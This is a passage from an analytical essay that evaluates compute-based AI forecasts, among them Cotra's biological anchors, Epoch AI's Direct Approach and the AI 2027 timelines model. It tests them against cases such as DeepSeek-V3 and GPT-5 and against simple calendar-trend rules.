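|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 2.8 years; horizon doubles every 7 months | The same |
| Twofold a year | 3.9 years; every 10 months | 5.6 years; every 15 months |
| None | 6.3 years; every 17 months | Never, once the multiplier stops growing |

The forecasters agree exactly in the top row, which describes the years from which they took their growth rates. In the middle row, their estimates of effective compute diverge slowly. They differ by a factor of 1.7 after one year, which is less than the error in many outside estimates of one model's training compute, and by a factor of 5 after three years. In practice the gap would take longer to grow, because the multiplier doesn't slow at once. With λ at 1, effective compute would still grow 0.68 powers of ten in the first year of the slowdown, which is closer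 to the calendar forecast than to the compute forecast.

A multiplier that depends on scale would produce a similar slowdown for a different reason. The Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with scale, so it would stop growing when training runs did, even if laboratories kept finding new ideas at the same rate. Telling the two causes apart would require a period in which training compute levelled off while experimental compute kept rising.

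### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model under American export controls, which kept the best chips from Chinese companies. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a restricted version of Nvidia's H100. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, eleven times as many. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind Josephson's essay, rates Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

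DeepSeek's figure, which some people doubted, fits the model's design. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual six operations per parameter per token give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas and got 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that V3 does not evade earlier scaling laws. That conclusion concerns only training compute, because the formulas take the model's size and data as given and don't predict how well it performs.

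DeepSeek's V3 refutes the idea that one can rank models from different companies by chip-hours, and the claim that export controls keep a country's companies far from the frontier. It does not show that compute matters little to DeepSeek, whose chief executive said the company's problem was chip bans, not money.

Effective compute can easily account for this case. If V3 matches Llama on an eleventh of the chip-hours, its multiplier relative to Meta's method is 11. But this calculation, done after both models are out, would have produced a multiplier for any score. The figure also combines several things. DeepSeek used a number format with fewer bits and reduced the time its chips spent waiting for one another, which saves chip-hours but not operations. In post-training, it taught V3 to reason by distilling R1, another of its own models, whose training is not in the total. By Lu's proposed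 "logical compute", which counts every parameter for every token, V3 used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times its physical total, and looks much less efficient.

DeepSeek had already validated V3's two main architectural features in its previous model, V2. Before V3's training run began, a forecaster could have used the efficiency gains measured in V2 to predict V3's score. The result could then have shown the multiplier to be wrong.

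Research-input models need to count all research and development compute, not just the final training run. DeepSeek's total excludes earlier research and trial experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that both OpenAI and Chinese companies use about a tenth of their research and development compute for final runs. If that held for DeepSeek, its V3 programme used roughly 28 million chip-hours. That is modest by American standards, but it is not evidence that algorithms improve without experiments.

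### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI departed more sharply from trend. It had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to keep up. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on coding and search. Other developers had also held back. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

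Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Reasoning methods then reduced the pretraining compute needed roughly tenfold, as described in the previous section. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer cuts pretraining from $200 million to $20 million and keeps post-training at $2 million. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, so the efficiency multiplier rises about ninefold.

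That a smaller final run beat GPT-4.5 refutes the claim that a better model needs a bigger one. It also counts against the extreme form of scale dependence that Cunningham and colleagues described, C = min(A, T) × T. Under that formula, if compute already limited GPT-4.5, no improvement in method could have let a smaller run beat it. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho likewise notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

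Effective compute can still explain GPT-5's result because its multiplier can rise. The higher multiplier has some independent support, since researchers estimated the tenfold saving from earlier models, not from GPT-5's scores. A forecaster who knew the size of GPT-5's pretraining run could have used that estimate to predict the result. Outsiders don't know the size, so they can say only that the explanation fits. They could also remove the anomaly by changing what counts toward T. If GPT-4.5 had generated training data for GPT-5, they could include GPT-4.5's compute, as one could with distillation, and GPT-5 would have the larger total.

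GPT-4.5 provides a better test of the effect of compute alone. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a curve through eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, then used it to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the pretraining compute should be. GPT-4.5 was on or above the curve. The curve came from another company's models, so the prediction could have failed. But GPT-4.5 came about two years after GPT-4, and a multiplier growing threefold a year would have increased effective compute another ninefold, which should have put GPT-4.5 clearly above the curve. A result close to the curve would suggest that OpenAI's pretraining methods improved more slowly than that, or that the Llama curve is too steep for GPT models.

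We can't use GPT-5 or the wider pause in training runs to determine whether the multiplier rises with time or with compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so experimental compute kept growing while the final training run shrank. The multiplier should therefore have kept rising under either hypothesis. The evidence contradicts only the slowdown model's simplifying assumption that training and experimental compute move together.

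Epoch AI also thinks a shortage of experimental compute helps to explain why GPT-5 was small. Reasoning methods needed extensive testing, tests on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have needed more compute, and competition left OpenAI little time. This explanation fits the research-input models, but Epoch AI inferred it from outside the company. Epoch AI expected the reduction in training compute to be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to match it in eight months, after which developers could increase it only by increasing the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The accuracy of this prediction depends on how much compute OpenAI uses, not on how well GPT-6 performs.

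## What compute-based forecasts ruled out, and how they fared

Several forecasts based on effective compute are now old enough to compare with events. The forecasters revised them publicly, so we can also see which assumption they dropped each time a number was wrong, and which they kept.

### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a company could afford to train a transformative model. She estimated the compute needed with 2020 algorithms by taking a weighted average of several guesses, based largely on biology, such as how much computation a human brain performs. Then she projected how higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would close the gap between that requirement and GPT-3, which had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. Her median date was in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved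 the median to 2043.

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relies on a review by John Crox to compare the growth rates in these forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency multiplier | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

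Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. Both could have been badly wrong, and both can be checked without a capability score. She left out the growing length of training runs, which explains part of the error in training compute. But about three quarters of the total shortfall, on a log scale, came from her forecast of algorithmic progress. Alexander puts the gap to be closed at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold.

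Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, which is about 1.7-fold progress a year. She then lowered this rate because she thought researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, but not for a transformative model that did not exist yet, and such a model might need progress on several separate problems at once. This adjustment explains roughly a third of her error on algorithms. The rest came from Hernandez and Brown's estimate, which measured progress towards an easy target.

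Alexander treats the threefold rate as the true value, but it is an estimate from past models, with the weaknesses described earlier. Whitfill's correction for selection bias would reduce that rate to about 12 per cent a year, in which case Cotra's 30 per cent was too high. Crox also put the later growth rates into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030, which Alexander says matches current opinion. This is only agreement between forecasts, because the milestone hasn't arrived and no one can yet check either date against the outcome.

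Strictly speaking, the report ruled out very little. According to Alexander, it gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, so an arrival around 2030 would be unlikely under the model but would not contradict it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought even this range was too narrow, because Cotra had used single fixed values for the rate of algorithmic progress and for how fast compute gets cheaper. If she had used distributions, a sensitivity analysis might have shown how much the forecast depended on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist briefly made a similar point in an essay that mainly criticised the assumption that Moore's law would continue.

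Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that a new paradigm would arrive that nobody could fit into "algorithmic progress". Alexander replies that no such shift has occurred, since better methods have remained measurable as multiples of compute. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any improvement in scores, including one from a new paradigm, can be expressed as a multiple of compute unless the old method could never reach the new score. Alexander has a stronger case when he credits Yudkowsky with predicting earlier dates. Yudkowsky reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something else before the 2050s.

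### Can a requirement be wrong?

Suppose a forecaster said in 2020 that a milestone would need 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and a laboratory later reaches it with 10²⁹ FLOP. The forecaster could conclude that algorithms had improved 100,000-fold and that the requirement was right. The same reasoning would work for a run of any size, so if the estimate of algorithmic progress comes from the milestone itself, no run could be evidence against the requirement.

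Suppose researchers had compared old and new methods in controlled runs and found a multiplier of 1,000. The successful run then had an effective compute of 10³² FLOP, so the requirement was a hundred times too high. Such a finding is possible in principle, but researchers can only extrapolate the upward multiplier it depends on. At 10²² FLOP, the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues already ranged from a few hundred to tens of thousands. With that much uncertainty, a requirement would have to be wrong by several powers of ten before anyone could be sure it was wrong.

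An error of that size also makes little difference to the forecast date. With effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year, a requirement set a thousand times too high moves the date back by less than three years. This is one reason Cotra's strange anchors, such as the computation done by animal brains over all of evolution, mattered less than her critics expected. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, and that keeping only the human brain anchor barely changes the result.

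Forecasters can test low estimates of the compute a milestone requires sooner than high ones, which stand until the milestone arrives. A low estimate fails if effective compute passes it and the milestone still hasn't been reached. Cotra's estimate for an AI that only needs to plan a few seconds ahead is a partial example of such a failure. Current models complete most tasks that take people seconds, and Alexander concludes that this was not enough for general AI.

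### A requirement derived from prediction loss

Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, set its compute requirement in advance, based on the prediction loss at which an expert judge could no longer tell a model's scientific paper from a human's.

A model's loss can be used to estimate how much text a judge needs to tell its writing from a person's. Let L₀ be the loss of a perfect predictor. When a model's loss is L, each token of human text gives an ideal judge, on average, L − L₀ units of evidence that a person wrote it, measured in the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a judge wants odds of 100 to 1, which is 4.6 units. Epoch AI assumed that people need about 53 times as much text as an ideal judge, and that the text should remain convincing for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens. At 21,000 tokens, the geometric mean of that range, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, so the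 model's excess loss, L − L₀, can be at most 4.6 / 400, or about 0.012.

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues turns this into compute. With N parameters and D training tokens, Epoch AI's version is

L − L₀ = 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Reaching 0.012 with the least compute takes about 10¹⁴ parameters and 1.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens, ten thousand times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 trained on. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 10³² FLOP with 2023 methods.

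This requirement doesn't depend on anyone having seen the milestone, and a laboratory could measure how close its model's loss was. But it is extremely sensitive to the judge. In this formula, halving the permitted excess loss raises the compute about ninetyfold. Epoch AI took the factor of 53 from an internal poll, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th of 290. Changing the factor from 10 to 290 lowers the requirement from around 10³⁷ FLOP to around 10²⁷.

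Epoch AI also considered the result a soft upper bound, because someone might find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating human text so closely. It therefore moved the whole distribution towards 10²⁵ FLOP, multiplying each value's distance from that point on a log scale by 5/7, so a requirement of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. Lowering the estimate makes sense, but the scaling law doesn't determine the 5/7. Because the original figure was an upper bound, only a late arrival of automated research could contradict it.

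The model's default settings gave a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th percentile of 2084. No economic change like the industrial revolution had happened by the end of 2025, and ruling out arrival by then lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 to about 52 per cent. It would take decades without transformative AI to clearly contradict the model.

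Epoch AI published a log of changes to its forecast. In July 2023 it replaced its own poll on algorithmic progress with a published estimate from computer vision, which outsiders could check. It also changed how the model updates on training runs that have not produced transformative AI, so that each one counts against low compute requirements. This is a legitimate way to use the evidence, but the estimated requirement rises for as long as transformative AI does not arrive. Until January 2024, the charts showed probabilities on the condition that transformative AI would arrive before 2100, so they gave no chance that it would not. Removing the condition put that chance at about 9 per cent.

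### AI 2027 and how hard each doubling is

In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems automate coding in March 2027 and superintelligence arrives within about a year. Scott Alexander, who wrote the retrospective on Cotra, also rewrote the scenario's drafts. Eli Lifland, one of the main authors, explained the forecast in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. He prefers to forecast from effective compute rather than calendar time because neither investment nor hiring can keep growing at current rates for long, while AI could speed up research. He therefore models METR's time horizon as a function of the logarithm of effective compute and asks how long a horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers.

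The model's most important parameter, d, is the doubling difficulty growth factor. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes τ powers of ten of effective compute, the next takes d × τ, the one after that d² × τ, and so on. If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard. If d is less than 1, the total for infinitely many doublings is finite:

τ + dτ + d²τ + … = τ / (1 − d)

The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, doubling every 4.5 months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, τ is about 0.375. The table shows how many powers of ten of effective compute it would take to reach the horizons two of the forecasters thought a "superhuman coder" would need, 1.5 months for Nikola Jurkovic and ten years for Lifland.

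| Value of d | 1.5 months | 10 years | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 6.1 | Never |
| 0.92 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

With tenfold growth per year, each of these numbers is also a number of years. Changing d from 1 to 0.9 cuts three years from Lifland's forecast without changing any measurement of compute or algorithms. With d at 0.9, the choice of horizon also hardly affects the forecast, even though the two forecasters' thresholds differed by a factor of about 80.

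The physicist who writes as titotal objected to this curve in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), pointing out that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A model that began at one nanosecond would still reach an infinite horizon before the end of 2029. titotal also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other reached a horizon of only a few months.

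In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that many curves fit the data. On the nanosecond example, they answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a less capable model has further to go before doublings become easy. This adjustment makes the starting horizon matter, as it should, but doesn't show that doublings become easier.

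Their case for faster-than-exponential growth is conceptual. An AI that is better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and the horizon can become infinite at a finite effective compute only if it grows faster than exponentially. They add that long projects depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can manage a hundred-year project needs to learn little more to manage a 500-year one. The argument about the end point is reasonable, given their definition of the horizon, but it doesn't establish when growth starts to speed up. It is also consistent with nearly exponential growth for another ten doublings, followed by a sharp rise.

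Lifland told AXRP that his belief in an eventual speed-up is not very sensitive to past data, so fitting d to those data feels to him a little like cheating. He estimated how much easier longer tasks would be before he knew what his answers implied for d, gave some weight to the fit with past horizons, and settled on a median of 0.92. Thomas Kwa's note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), reports that changing d can move the arrival of full coding automation in the project's later model from 2028 to 2049.

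### What the authors changed

Some of titotal's criticisms led to changes in the forecast dates. The model assumed that AI assistance already made research 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrived. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI assistance had slowed research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its speed without AI, which makes no sense.

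The cause was an error in the code. The program calculated the speedup halfway to the milestone as the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. The authors had meant to average only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. Correcting this moved the median nine months later. With other fixes, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, the median under Lifland's parameters moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

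Lifland later described a deeper mistake. In the model, if AI made research twice as fast at a given moment, algorithms improved twice as fast from then on. But easy improvements run out, so the same research effort achieves less later.

titotal also discovered that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model. Members of the project had used that graph to argue that new METR results supported them. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledged that they should have labelled it better. They added that the real model had predicted lower horizons for 2025, so the new results would have looked like even stronger support. This may be true, but a forecast has to be on record before the data arrive for the comparison to count as a test, and the curve on record was a different one.

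The project replaced the model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. AI Futures Project said the new model put full coding automation three to five years later, largely because AI would speed up research less along the way. The date moved back even though the milestone had become easier. The old milestone, a superhuman coder, had to match a workforce with 30 times as many engineers, each working 30 times as fast. The new one, an "automated coder", only has to be good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for software.

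The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. A later 2026 update from the project moved the dates slightly earlier again and expressed somewhat more confidence in the modelling.

The project's own grading of the scenario's early predictions, published in early 2026, found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly two thirds of the predicted pace in 2025. That is a modest miss for a scenario with specific numbers. Its most consequential claim, about March 2027, cannot be checked yet.

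### GPT-4, GPT-5 and a factor of 10,000

In the AI Futures Model, GPT-5 has about 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, which was released 29 months earlier. That is growth of about 45-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Crox's review. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If so, and if GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, algorithms must account for more than a thousandfold of the gain.

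One can calculate almost the same number from the scores alone. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of 61. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimated that the horizon rises by 0.454 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute. On that estimate, a 61-fold gain corresponds to about 8,600 times the effective compute.

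The agreement would be impressive if the AI Futures Project had derived its 10,000 from research inputs and compute without using horizons. But its model is calibrated on past progress, and one of its developers has used effective compute, the ECI and "years of recent progress" as interchangeable units for the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Used this way, effective compute is only a convenient unit, so the 10,000 can't explain why GPT-5 is better.

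### Predictions made before the result

OpenAI made a much riskier prediction before GPT-4 had finished training. According to its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, researchers trained small models with the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. They fitted a power law to the results and predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was accurate, and almost any other loss would have shown that the power law was wrong. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its average success on a set of programming problems.

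These predictions used raw training compute, and the method stayed the same across runs, so the efficiency multiplier was always 1. Over a 10,000-fold range of compute, they support the scaling law of a single method, which is the part of effective compute that was never circular, but they don't test the multiplier. The report also described a task on which performance got worse with scale in smaller models and then improved in GPT-4, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a decline. OpenAI gave the compute only relative to GPT-4's, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation in FLOP.

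David Owen of Epoch AI tested how far this extends to benchmarks in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He fitted performance against compute for eleven model architectures and extrapolated to models with ten times more compute. The predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average over a collection of hard language tasks, and by about 18 for individual tasks. A forecaster who predicts 50 per cent on one task should therefore not be surprised by 32 or 68, but the average across many tasks is stable enough to be useful. Gadre and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted average error from loss.

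### Against raw compute and the calendar

If effective compute is more than a change of units, it should predict the performance of new models better than raw compute or a linear trend over time does. Raw compute is the easier of the two to beat, since DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with a fraction of the chip-hours, and GPT-5 probably beat GPT-4.5 with less compute.

Forecasts based on calendar time alone are much harder to beat. A rough comparison is possible for one year. In February 2025, the leading model in METR's measurements, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about an hour at 50 per cent reliability. AXRP puts the leading horizon in early 2026 at about 14 hours, which METR later lowered to about 12. Here is what several rules would have predicted, starting from one hour.

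| Rule | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|
| Raw compute up 3.6-fold, 0.454 per cent per 1 per cent | 1.8 hours |
| Effective compute up 10.7-fold, same response | 2.9 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, METR's trend since 2019 | 3.3 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months, each doubling 10 per cent shorter (*AI 2027*) | 7.7 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, the 2024–2025 trend as *AI 2027* reported it | 10.8 hours |

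The simplest rule, a straight line through the most recent year or so of data, predicted best. The effective compute rule did slightly worse than the long-run trend in time, and a higher efficiency multiplier would not have helped. Effective compute would have grown faster, but the same past horizons would then imply a smaller increase in horizon for each 1 per cent increase in effective compute, so the forecast for the next year would be about the same.

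This comparison covers one year and one pair of models, and the later measurement is near the limit of what METR's tasks can test. The *AI 2027* numbers were for horizons at 80 per cent reliability and leave out the speed-up from AI research assistants. It would also have been hard to know in early 2025 that the recent trend was the one to follow, since METR warned that it could be a one-time boost. But the comparison gives no sign that effective compute's extra parameters improved the forecast while inputs kept growing. A forecaster who wanted to use it would have to show that it predicts better than both the seven-month and 3.5-month trend lines when compute growth slows.

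Good out-of-sample comparisons would need forecasters to write down all the rules before the models appear. They rarely do this, partly because outsiders don't know the next model's training compute and so can't apply the compute rules until long after its release, if ever.

### Revisions that took a risk

Lakatos judged a revised theory by whether it predicted something new. The bug fix in *AI 2027* should not count either way, since it restored the intended model. Cotra's critics raised the multiplier for algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3 because the evidence on algorithms had changed. The change also produced a new prediction, general AI around 2030, which could prove wrong within a few years. The revision becomes degenerating only if general AI does not arrive around 2030 and its defenders respond by lowering the multiplier without predicting anything else.

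The Direct Approach is harder to defend by this standard. The 5/7 adjustment moved probability towards earlier dates and implied nothing else that anyone could check. Replacing a poll with published measurements was an improvement, because a later experiment could contradict the measurements.

The AI Futures Model's forecast dates have moved in both directions, as one would expect if the forecasters respond to evidence. Kokotajlo's median shifted by about a year and a half in one quarter. No single quarter's results can refute a distribution wide enough to permit such shifts. Publishing probabilities for outcomes due within months, such as the leading model's score on a given benchmark by a given date, would be more informative.

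Lifland and Kokotajlo defend their model by arguing that people have to make decisions anyway. In their view, someone choosing whether to spend years in law school is relying on a forecast of AI even if they refuse to make one, and a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They compare their scenario to the war games that armed forces use to prepare for conflicts nobody can predict. titotal replies that people should then choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and that a shoddy model may make them more confident than they were before.

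Both have a point, but the history of the bug favours publishing. If the forecast had been an unexplained hunch that superhuman coders would arrive in 2027, titotal would have had no interpolation to run backwards. Because the code was public, a critic working in spare time found an error that had moved the forecast by nine months, and readers could see how much depended on one judgment about d. Publishing also exposed the remaining weakness, which is that the forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. When titotal drew six curves through roughly the same data, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to never.

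The revised model makes one risky prediction that needs neither a multiplier nor a date. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect the ECI to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, while time horizons bend upwards. Since both depend on the same effective compute, the prediction can be tested by comparing the two published scores, without estimating effective compute. With d at 0.92, if a doubling of the horizon takes six ECI points today, it should take only about 2.6 points ten doublings later. If d is 1, it will still take six.

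*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a roughly straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, which is consistent with a d of 1, but the models it used covered too little of the range to rule out a slight curve. Checking the prediction over the next ten doublings will require measurements of much longer tasks. Lifland described METR's current suite as basically saturated and said people were giving up on creating harder benchmarks because it is so difficult.
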